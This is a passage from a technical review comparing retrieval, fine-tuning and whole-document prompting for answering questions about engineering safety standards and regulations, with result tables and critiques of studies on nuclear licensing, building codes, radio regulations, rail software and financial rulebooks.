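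The results were much weaker on longer documents. On multiple-choice comprehension questions about 265 passages of about 5,000 tokens each, training on 455 million tokens of rewrites raised accuracy from 39.3% to only 57.0%. Looking up a single limit resembles the Wikipedia test, but a question that depends on a scope clause, a definition and an exception many pages apart is probably closer to the long-document test. Combining facts is not always a barrier, though, since the same Qwen model rose from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that combined facts from several news articles.

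Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subjects that need intensive numerical reasoning or that change quickly, and many safety standards do both. They also present their method as a complement to retrieval, not a replacement. Paraphrasing safety standards is also risky. The prompts tell the writing model to keep strictly to the source, but a rewrite that turns "shall" into "should", or drops "or less" after 900 °F, would train the model on a requirement that does not exist. Someone would have to check thousands of rewrites for every page.

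Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, argue that storing text in a model's weights is less difficult than finding it again. They use continued pretraining to store documents in a separate part of the network, then supervised fine-tuning to train the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for producing the right passage. On about 170,000 news documents, all newer than the model's original training data, the system matched strong retrieval systems in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times faster.

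When the reward accepted passages with a similar meaning, the model could earn it with passages that were similar but incorrect, so the researchers compared the exact wording instead. A passage that a model writes from memory looks just like a quotation, and engineers can tell whether it is one only by comparing it with the document.

### Does learning new facts cause errors?

In 2024 many researchers suspected that training a model on unfamiliar facts encouraged it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now very old. They first asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs without documents, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on other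 questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its answers to the other questions got worse, roughly linearly. Once the unknown facts it had learned made up a tenth of the training set, test accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower. The same amount of known facts raised accuracy by about 0.7 points.

The damage was worst when every training example was unknown. Test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% after 50 passes. On the test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points.

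Gekhman and colleagues concluded that stopping training early avoids most of the harm. But the model had learned few of the unknown facts by that point, so stopping early is little help to someone who is fine-tuning a model to teach it the unknown facts in a standard.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the effect and found a remedy. They trained small open models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

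Their remedy is self-distillation. They save a copy of the model early in training, then add a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's. The drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. LoRA alone did not have this benefit.

The same paper offers the explanation that new facts mainly damage the old facts they resemble, which is awkward for standards. The researchers trained models on invented places and their countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million random codes reduced it by at most 4 points. With 10,000 places, the damage rose steadily as the new names became more similar to real ones.

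The experiment used place names, not clauses. But NB-3200 and NB-3600 are much more alike than Bergadena and Milan, and successive editions of a clause may differ by one number. If the explanation also holds for clauses, a model that learns a limit from one edition would be most likely to lose the limits in the most similar clauses and editions. Repeated updates would make this worse.

A fine-tuned model may also repeat new facts where they don't apply. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model fine-tuned on a standard could therefore give a real limit for the wrong component.

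### Format and vocabulary

Fine-tuning is much better at changing how a model responds than at teaching it new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the models picked up the question-and-answer format within one or two passes, before they had learned many new facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the model learned the format but almost no new facts. It answered 95% of the training questions about facts it already knew, learned 1% of the unknown facts, and kept its earlier knowledge almost intact. A company that wants a model to use its own terms and report layout, and intends to supply the clauses by retrieval, could use this kind of training.

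The best-documented example in a regulated field comes from the National University of Singapore. Software that checks a building design against the regulations needs each rule written as a program, and programmers normally write these by hand. For example, one rule requires at least 2.2 metres of headroom in sheltered car parks, so the program has to find the car parks in a digital model of the building, measure the headroom and compare it with the limit.

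Shi, Solihin and Yeoh (2025), in *Fine-tuning a large language model for automated code compliance of building regulations*, trained a model to write the first draft of a script from a building rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, with QLoRA on 656 pairs of rules and finished scripts from a real project. Of the rules, 384 contain explicit numerical limits and 272 are descriptive, such as a requirement that a room "shall be ventilated". The loss counted only the script's tokens, so the model was trained to produce code rather than to memorise the rule, which is always in the prompt.

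The researchers tested the system, called BuildThemis, on 79 further pairs. They scored each draft with the F3 version of CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings of the generated and reference code and gives most weight to how much of the reference the draft covers. The model did best after 10 passes over the data. In the later passes, its average scores on numerical and descriptive rules differed by no more than 0.003. Retrieving similar scripts from the training set and adding them to the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's scores significantly, most of all where the first draft was poor.

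In a follow-up study, *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with larger general-purpose models. They reduced the scripts to skeletons, which keep the names and arrangement of the functions but omit their contents. They trained Mistral 7B on 664 pairs and tested it on 68. The general-purpose models were not trained on these pairs but received one or two similar examples in the prompt. The table gives the better result for each of these models by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn its skeleton into the reference.

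| Model | Edit distance (lower is better) | Mismatch in names and positions (lower is better) | CodeBERTScore precision | CodeBERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 25.93 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 22.24 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.68 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 24.15 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.40 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
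| GPT-5.2 | 30.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.46 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With fine-tuning alone, the small model was clearly ahead on the names and positions of functions, but it did not have the lowest edit distance. The reference scripts follow one project's conventions, with names such as "GetStoreySlab", which a model can reproduce after training on hundreds of those scripts but would otherwise have to guess. Even human experts who encode the same rules disagree by about 0.63 on a related measure. The result is therefore good evidence that 664 examples can teach a house style, but weak evidence that the small model understands building rules better than the large ones, which newer models have since overtaken. Some test rules also shared their text or their reference skeleton with training rules.

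The fine-tuned model's drafts also contained surplus code, with an average of 21.6 classes and functions that were not in the reference. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 18.6. For a fire rule that limits the travel distance inside a flat to 20 m, the fine-tuned model invented more than 15 irrelevant functions.

Neither study ran the generated code on a building to see whether it gave the right verdict. The second study could not detect a wrong limit, because the skeletons leave out the function contents, where a limit such as 20 m would normally be. A full script with 2.4 m in place of 2.2 m would probably score only slightly lower on similarity. The group's attribution study comes closer to the question because it removed one word of a rule at a time and measured how much less probable the correct script became. For the headroom rule, only the largest of three models, with 22 billion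 parameters, relied strongly on "2.2 metres". Shi and colleagues caution that these scores show what influences a model's output, not whether it is correct.

Fine-tuning may not be the only way to do this work. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) studies agents that write the checking code themselves, without a library of machine-readable rules. Jack Shi, the lead developer of BuildThemis, told DataDrivenAEC's *Rethinking Compliance with AI* (2025) that preparing and cleaning the data took most of the effort, and that a small, accurate dataset can be far more effective than a large, messy one. Shi expects the main users to be programmers, who would correct a draft instead of starting from scratch.

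## Which gives more correct answers, retrieval or fine-tuning?

When the answer is in the text, retrieval usually gives more correct answers than fine-tuning, as long as the search finds the right passage. Fine-tuning has done better in some tests, mainly where the training examples closely resembled the test questions or where answers scored higher for matching the style of a document. The evidence for safety standards is mostly indirect. It comes from licence applications, news events, a building code, radio regulations and the rulebook of a student racing competition, and most of the models tested are now old.

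The comparison closest to regulated engineering is *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study that tried both methods on nuclear licensing. Before a US nuclear plant raises its power output, its owner usually has to ask the NRC to amend the licence. The application often exceeds 150 pages and draws on roughly 10,000 pages of other documents, such as the plant's operating limits and safety analysis report. The study used the Joseph M. Farley plant's application for a 1.7% power increase.

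### 450 questions about one application

A language model extracted three facts from each page of the Farley application and turned them into 450 questions. Other models answered the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the original fact. Answers that only repeated the question scored an average of 5.

The test compared three models. AiVA, the laboratory's own assistant, runs on GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 3B is a small open model. Phi-3.5 is another small model, which the researchers had fully fine-tuned on about 2 million documents from ADAMS, the NRC's public database. Each model answered first without search and then with two kinds of search. One was TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25 that matches words, and the other was Atomic Canyon's search model, which specializes in nuclear vocabulary.

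| Model | No retrieval | TF-IDF search | Atomic Canyon search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiVA (GPT-4o) | 58.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3.5, fine-tuned | 49.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 |

Retrieval raised the score of Llama, the model with the least knowledge of the subject, by 8 to 11 points. It lowered AiVA's score by 6 to 12 points, and it either lowered the fine-tuned model's score or left it unchanged. The specialized nuclear search did worse than simple word matching with all three models.

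Without retrieval, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 beat Llama by 16.5 points. These scores seem to favour fine-tuning for small models, but the table has no row for Phi-3.5 before fine-tuning, and it may already have been ahead of Llama.

It is also unclear whether the search could have found the answers. In an earlier experiment on the same plant, Mapes and colleagues left the application out of the searchable collection because the aim was to help someone write it. They do not say whether they did the same here. If they did, the search could supply an answer only when the same fact appeared in another document, and for many questions it would have filled the prompt with distractors. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, had the advantage of training on documents that included the Farley application.

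This overlap could have raised the model's score, since a model can learn part of a document without memorising all of it. The researchers argue that the overlap is not a serious problem, because a model that had memorised the application would have scored much higher than 60. But training made only three passes over the database, far fewer than the hundreds of exposures that models seem to need for rare facts, so a middling score is unsurprising even if the training data contained every answer.

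The grading was probably too lenient for work with standards. In the researchers' worked example, the question is which standard the uncertainty calculation for a flow meter follows, and the reference answer is ASME PTC 19.1. The model's output, "PTC 19.1-1985", adds an edition that is not in the reference answer but still gets 95 out of 100.

### Drafting the application

Mapes and colleagues also had the models write the Farley application one section at a time, covering the 82 sections the NRC expects. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each draft and the real text. The plain prompt named only the section and the plant, while a longer prompt added the matching sections from other plants' applications as examples. This test did include Phi-3.5 without fine-tuning.

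| What the researchers compared | With example sections | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, no retrieval | 0.376 | 0.243 |
| Four models, TF-IDF search | 0.372 | 0.242 |
| Four models, Atomic Canyon search | 0.373 | 0.243 |
| Phi-3.5 before fine-tuning | 0.356 | 0.229 |
| Phi-3.5 after fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.260 |

Retrieval did not significantly change the average score with either prompt. With the plain prompt, however, both searches raised the scores of Llama and the untuned Phi-3.5 and lowered those of AiVA and the fine-tuned Phi-3.5.

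Fine-tuning raised the similarity from 0.356 to 0.374 when the prompt included examples, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.008). With the plain prompt, the gain was larger but not significant (*p* = 0.12). Each test used three pairs of scores from Phi-3.5 before and after fine-tuning, one pair without retrieval and one with each search method. All the pairs come from the same application, so it is unclear whether the gain would recur at another plant. Adding the example sections to the prompt helped much more, raising the untuned model's score by 0.127, about seven times the 0.018 gain from fine-tuning with examples.

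Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a draft is correct. The real applications from other plants scored well against Farley's, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure detects small differences poorly, such as a plant-specific number. A draft that contained another plant's figures could therefore score almost as well as a correct one.

An expert reviewed one section, on the mechanisms that move the control rods, and found errors of this kind. The fine-tuned model essentially copied the Catawba plant's text and then added pages of irrelevant material. It may have copied from the prompt rather than from memory, since the prompt contained other plants' versions of the section. When the researchers changed the number of examples, the model made up details instead.

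AiVA wrote a more plausible paragraph, but it gave a coolant temperature of 554.2 °F where the Farley application has 541.1 °F. With retrieval it gave 553.8 °F, which was still wrong. It also named the 1974 Edition of ASME Section III as the code of record instead of the 1968 Edition with addenda through Winter 1969. In both drafts AiVA described safety reviews that nobody had carried out.

### Learning about new events

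Tests on recent news avoid one weakness of the Idaho study, because the models cannot have learned the answers in their original training. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison that later researchers often cite. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written with GPT-4's help, about US events from August to November 2023.

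Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, repeated the idea with more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024. Their questions were "multi-hop", which means that the answer depends on combining several facts. They also added supervised fine-tuning on questions with answers, which Ovadia and colleagues had not tried. Both groups tested Mistral 7B:

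| Method | 2023 events | 2024 events, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases | 58.8% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | not tested | 81.3% |

Retrieval gave far more correct answers than continued pretraining in both studies. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage helped a little, but Tang and colleagues used thousands to match retrieval. In the 2023 test, continued pretraining reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%. Combining the methods did not help. Mistral with retrieval scored 87.5% before fine-tuning and at most 83.0% after it.

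In the 2024 test, supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points on all three models. This is the strongest result in favour of fine-tuning, but it depends on how Yang and colleagues made their questions. They split the articles into 200-token passages, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions per passage. They trained on the DeepSeek-R1 questions and tested on the GPT-4 questions. For most test questions, the fine-tuned model had therefore already been trained on questions and answers about the same passage.

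To get the same benefit, a company would need good training questions and answers about every clause of its standards, because it could not count on a similar gain for any clause not covered in training.

Yang and colleagues also gave the two models different tasks. They gave the fine-tuned model an extra output layer that could only choose one of the four options, and trained it to do so. They gave the model with retrieval no such training, only three worked examples. Engineers rarely ask multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model with retrieved passages, so their results don't show whether a combined system, such as Bolton and colleagues' DRAFT, would do even better.

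The weak result for continued pretraining may also be partly due to the set-up. The researchers divided the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens for this training, but their general settings cut off every training sequence at 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, most of the text was never used in training.

### A building code and the Radio Regulations

Two studies ran tests on regulations, but neither compared retrieval with fine-tuning directly. Aqib and colleagues measured the two separately on the National Building Code of Canada. They had a model produce 1,436 sets of a passage, a question and an answer, then compared six search methods by how closely the retrieved text resembled the original passage.

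Elasticsearch, which ranks by BM25, scored highest at every setting, but the differences were small. With three retrieved passages, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.847 for plain TF-IDF and 0.819 for the weakest dense method. The measure gives credit for similar wording, so a search that returned a neighbouring clause could score nearly as well as one that found the right clause.

For the fine-tuning experiment, Aqib and colleagues trained six models with LoRA on 991 of the sets and tested them on the other 445. Every prompt included the correct passage, so the models could answer without having memorized the code. The main score was an F1 based on the words the answer shares with the reference. It rose for all six models, from 0.326 to 0.517 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.648 to 0.688 for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Mistral Small scored higher before fine-tuning than the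 five smaller models did after it.

In about 94% of the reference answers, most of the wording came from the passage. A model could therefore gain many points by learning to copy only the relevant sentences, without understanding the code any better. Copying is useful when an engineer wants the exact text of a requirement, but this test does not measure whether the models would apply the requirement correctly.

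Another problem is that the question in the published sample of the training data asks for the "requirements", although the passage is an explanatory note that offers "guidance" on accessible parking where no local rules exist. Most of the note's provisions use "should". A model trained on many such examples might learn to present informative text as normative.

The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union are binding international rules on the use of radio frequencies. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) tested retrieval, but not fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions about these rules. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.0% to 70.9% and an open 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's from 36% to 59%.

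In one example, retrieval corrected GPT-4o's figure for the maximum power flux-density that an Earth exploration satellite may produce at the geostationary orbit. Without retrieval, the model answered −168 dB(W/m²) and cited an article of the regulations in support. With the retrieved text, it gave the correct limit, −174 dB(W/m²).

The questions are less reliable. One language model wrote them, another judged them, and a person removed only the obviously illogical ones. At least one answer in the key looks wrong, for a question about which frequency band a resolution identifies for high-altitude platforms. According to GPT-4o's explanation, the retrieved text lists 25.25–27.0 GHz for transmissions to the platforms and 27.0–27.5 GHz for transmissions from them. Together these make 25.25–27.5 GHz, the option GPT-4o had chosen without retrieval. The key lists only 27.0–27.5 GHz as correct,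 so the model with retrieval was marked correct.

El Kassimi and colleagues report that their search found the right text for up to 97% of the questions, although they counted partial overlap as success. If that figure is roughly right, a better search would not have removed most of GPT-4o's remaining errors, which came from misreading the passages or from faulty questions.

### Putting the whole document in the prompt

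A developer can also skip the search and give the model the entire document. *DesignQA* (2024) tested this with the 140-page rulebook (about 70,000 tokens) of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and build a racing car. The tasks in the 1,449 questions include reciting a rule, listing every rule about a part such as the suspension, and deciding whether an engineering drawing complies with a rule.

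GPT-4o did much better with the whole rulebook than with simple retrieval, which often failed to supply the relevant rule. In a further experiment, LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 0.11 for reciting rules with simple retrieval and 0.70 when the researchers made sure the relevant text was in the prompt.

Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (*MCERF*, 2026) then built a better search for the same rulebook. The search treats each page as an image, which preserves the headings, tables and layout that text extraction can lose. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for three of the six tasks, and the average for all six.

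| Model and source of rules | Reciting a rule | Listing all relevant rules | Checking a drawing | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, page-image retrieval | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, whole rulebook | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini, simple retrieval | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini, page-image retrieval | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

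With GPT-4o, better retrieval closed about half of the gap, but giving the model the whole rulebook still produced the best average. GPT-5-mini with page-image retrieval scored slightly higher than that, and specialized versions of the system did better still on some tasks. But Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini with the whole rulebook, so the advantage may come from the newer model rather than the retrieval. They also ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

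The newer model was hardly better than the old one with simple retrieval, because it could not reproduce a rule that was missing from its prompt. Every version had difficulty listing all the relevant rules. Even with the entire rulebook in its prompt, GPT-4o scored only 0.42, which is a concern for compliance work, where a missing requirement can matter as much as a wrong one.

In the radio study, by contrast, putting full documents in the prompt barely helped GPT-4o, which scored 59.6% with them and 59.0% without. The Radio Regulations fill several volumes and are much longer than the racing rulebook, and El Kassimi and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the documents into the prompt. GPT-4o may have received only part of the text, or it may have failed to find the relevant passage in it. Whole-document prompting therefore looks promising for a single standard of moderate length,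 but it can cost up to 25 times as much as retrieval. Current models can handle far longer prompts than GPT-4o and might do better on the radio questions.

### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Fine-tuning did best where a model could score well by learning a form of answer. Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on QASC, a set of general science questions that do not depend on recent events. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 35% to 81%, close to its final score on the 2024 events. Since the science questions required little new knowledge, much of the gain on both tests probably came from learning how to choose among the options. That skill would not help a model give a designer the temperature limit for a heater sheath.

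Model size also affects how much retrieval helps, because the model has to use the text that the search returns. In the radio study, retrieval added 23 points for the model with 14 billion parameters but only 3 for one with 1.5 billion. GPT-4o gained 12, perhaps because it could already answer more of the questions without retrieval.

Another of the Idaho experiments tested reading separately from document search. Mapes and colleagues asked for the design temperature and pressure of the control rod mechanisms at the Byron and Braidwood plants. When they supplied 14 relevant pages by hand, AiVA found the correct values of 650 °F and 2,500 psia. Two small models, including the fine-tuned Phi-3.5, failed with the same pages. Results from such small models are weak evidence about current ones such as Claude Fable 5, which did best in the GEMS-RAG test.

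Search quality made a large difference as well. In the Byron and Braidwood experiment, AiVA also succeeded when MiniLM, a search model the researchers had fine-tuned, picked ten pages out of 10,530, but it failed with TF-IDF. The 450-question test used TF-IDF and Atomic Canyon but not MiniLM, so it may have understated how much retrieval could help AiVA.

A small test at the end of the Idaho study gives a better idea of what a capable model can do with documents. The researchers asked OpenAI's models for the design pressure of the reactor containment at six plants or pairs of units. Without document research, o1-pro and o3-mini-high each got two of the six right. In "deep research" mode, where the models spent about eight minutes per question analysing documents, o1-pro got four right and o3-mini-high got all six. But o3-mini-high answered the Braidwood question incorrectly when the researchers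 reworded it slightly and specified the unit of pressure by adding "in psig".

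## Does it help to fine-tune a model to read retrieved clauses?

Developers can also keep retrieving clauses for each question and fine-tune the model to pick out the relevant one and ignore the rest. In published tests, this helps weak models most. However, the training can also make a model rely on what it has memorised instead of the clause in its prompt.

### Practice with the right passage and the wrong ones

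In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question, the passage that answers it, several distractor passages, and a target answer with step-by-step reasoning and word-for-word quotes from the evidence. For the heater sheath, the prompt might include paragraph (b)(1)(vi) and four distractors from Subsection NH. The target answer would quote the 900 °F condition, then conclude that the designer may not use the subsection at 950 °F.

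Zhang and colleagues removed the right passage from some training examples, leaving only distractors, but kept the target answer so that the model would memorise it. The best share of examples with the right passage ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test set, so their results give no general rule.

Withholding the passage in this way seems a bad idea for safety standards, because it trains the model to state the 900 °F limit when nothing in the prompt supports it. If the target answer keeps its quotation, it also trains the model to quote a clause that isn't in the prompt.

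The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model. They tested it on medical research questions (PubMed), questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), and three sets of programming tasks based on software documentation. Higher scores are better.

| Method | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
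| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, with retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Adding retrieval to an ordinary fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five tests. That model had learned to answer without documents, and the extra text seems to have interfered with its answers. RAFT avoided this drop, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning without documents, so retrieval added almost nothing there.

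Part of RAFT's gain came from learning the expected form of answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the untuned model's very low scores to its failure to answer in that form. Removing the written reasoning lowered RAFT's score from 35.3 to 25.6 on HotpotQA and from 74.0 to 59.1 on Hugging Face, but raised it slightly on Torch Hub.

### DRAFT: training a model to assess rail software

Bolton and colleagues adapted RAFT for people who assess railway software. Their system, DRAFT, runs separate hybrid searches of the standard and the project's documents and passes the four best chunks from each to the model. The researchers hoped that training would stop the model from confusing the standard with the project's documents and from defending irrelevant chunks as evidence.

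They had documents from 13 real projects, 9,220 pages in all, and used 11 projects for training, one for validation and one for testing. They also divided their 577 questions into 465 for training and 56 each for validation and testing. They then built the training examples in four steps:

1. For each chunk of a project document, software shortlisted five training questions and GPT-4o chose the one that fitted best. About 15% of the questions referred to other parts of the standard, so the software supplied that text too.
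2. Software grouped between one and four chunks that matched the same question. It added the one to four chunks of the standard that ranked highest for that question.
3. GPT-4o wrote an answer from these chunks alone, with its reasoning, exact quotations from the project documents and a summary.
4. Software added distractors until the prompt held four chunks of each kind.

This produced 3,422 examples. The researchers used them to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini with LoRA, in one pass over about 9.8 million tokens.

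Unlike RAFT, DRAFT always gives the model some relevant project text, so the model never practises on a project with no relevant evidence. Missing evidence is one of the main things an assessor has to find. The distractors may also have been too easy, because software drew them from the rest of the collection, whereas a real search returns passages that look relevant but aren't.

#### What the training added

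A safety assessor rated answers to the 56 test questions from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. The average was 6.50 for the original GPT-4o-mini and 6.98 for the fine-tuned version, a rise of 7%. Both versions used retrieval, so the comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning but doesn't test whether fine-tuning could replace retrieval.

The difference of 0.48 points adds up to about 27 points over the whole test, so nine answers that each improved by three points would account for all of it. Bolton and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty. On a test this small, the gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the differences between the paired ratings had a standard deviation below about 1.8 points. In the abstract of the journal version, published in January 2026, Bolton and colleagues mention an improvement but give no percentage.

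Some of the changes in behaviour would be useful to an assessor. The fine-tuned model stopped discussing irrelevant chunks and found evidence that the original had overlooked. It also became less likely to make assumptions when the documentation was incomplete. The researchers count this as a weakness, but it may be an advantage in a safety assessment.

Assessors checked about 10% of the training answers. Of the answers they checked, they changed about 30% and made major changes to about 5%. The researchers decided that the other 90% did not need checking. If the unchecked answers were of the same quality, about 920 of them needed some change and about 150 needed a major one.

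The researchers also did not report how GPT-4o would have scored on the test. GPT-4o wrote the training answers, so a company could have skipped the training and used GPT-4o itself. The researchers doubt that fine-tuning is always worth the expense for organisations with access to the strongest models, and their doubt is more justified now that current models are far ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

#### Two editions in one test

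The questions came from EN 50128 and the retrieved text from its successor, EN 50716, but this mismatch probably did limited damage. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the official text of EN 50716, keeps the old numbering as far as practical and leaves some entries blank to preserve it. A question containing "see 6.2.4.13" should therefore usually lead to the right place.

The new standard rewrote the requirements on organisation and roles, updated the tables of techniques in Annex A, and made the rules on programming languages more general. Questions on these subjects are the most likely to conflict with the retrieved text. Both versions of the model faced this conflict, so it does not explain the gain, but it may have introduced errors into the training answers. Using either standard was legitimate at the time, since the Austrian standards body's edition, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen*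 (2024), allowed EN 50128 to be used until 30 October 2026.

### A similar test on financial rules

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested RAFT more recently on financial regulation, in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. Like many safety standards, these consist largely of short numbered provisions that state obligations. They chose small models because many financial firms cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider.

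The researchers used only 150 to 200 training examples and withheld the right passage in 30% of them. But they had GPT-4o-mini write the target answers and told it to say when the documents did not settle the question, so these examples trained the models to abstain, whereas the original recipe trained them to answer from memory. This version is better for safety standards. The distractors came from the researchers' own search system, so they resembled the retrieval errors the models would meet in use.

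The main score combines three measures:

score = (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) / 3

Entailment measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer, and contradiction measures how much the text conflicts with the answer. Obligation coverage is the share of obligations in the retrieved text that the answer includes. The table gives results for 150 questions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Three worked examples in the prompt | RAFT |
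|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Teuken 7B | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.659 | 0.666 | training failed |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.735 | 0.702 | training failed |

RAFT raised the scores of three models by 0.040 to 0.072, and the smallest model gained most. For Qwen, though, three worked examples in the prompt did just as well. A model with no fine-tuning had the highest score. Two of the five models could not be adapted successfully.

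These scores are also a poor measure of whether a model used the clauses. Qwen scored almost the same without retrieved passages (0.657) as with them (0.668). Deußer and colleagues found that the answers written without passages misstated obligations and cited nothing. Those answers scored well partly because vague statements rarely contradict a specific rule.

Obligation coverage is more informative. RAFT raised it from 30% to 41% for Qwen, so the answers still left out more than half of the obligations in the retrieved text. Some of the omitted obligations may have been irrelevant to the question, but an engineer would have to check each one.

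The training did not carry over well to other legal text. On Australian court cases, the fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals in two out of three comparisons. Deußer and colleagues conclude that a company should prepare separate training data for each body of rules. Two engineering standards are probably more alike than a rulebook and a court judgment, so scores might drop less when a model trained on one standard is used on another.

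### When memory overrides the clause

Suppose a model has learned the 900 °F limit in training and the NRC then lowers it to 850 °F. The search finds the amended paragraph and puts it in the prompt. The model may still give the engineer the old 900 °F limit while citing the amended paragraph.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that ordinary instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses) can make models rely more on the text in the prompt at first, then less as training continues. They point out that scores on standard benchmarks kept rising meanwhile, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the change.

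*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) traces the cause to the training examples. When the model can already answer many of them from memory, it can reduce its loss without using the passage, so training mainly strengthens what it has memorized. Repeated training on a single standard could create the same condition, because the model would be able to answer more from memory after each pass.

DRAFT is less exposed to this, since its answers depend on project documents that change from one job to the next. Bolton and colleagues hoped that the model would memorise the standard, and they used the same text of it throughout. But the model probably memorised little, because training made only one pass and the target answers quoted the project documents, not the standard.

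#### How often models ignore the prompt

The risk depends heavily on how the new information is presented. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three families of small models false statements about well-known facts, such as which sport Lionel Messi plays. When the false statement was a single sentence, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the instruction-tuned versions in 22% to 37%. When it came in a longer, coherent passage, both kinds followed it in 88% to 100% of cases.

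A model that sensibly ignores a false sentence about a footballer would do harm if it ignored an amended clause in the same way. Clauses tend to be terse and state a limit without arguing for it. If the finding holds for standards, a model would be more likely to ignore a lone table row than a full section with its heading and explanation.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) is more reassuring. When the prompt contained one coherent source, four of the five models tested followed it at least 94% of the time. An untuned model may also remember an obscure limit only weakly, so the retrieved text can easily override that memory. Fine-tuning on the standard would strengthen it.

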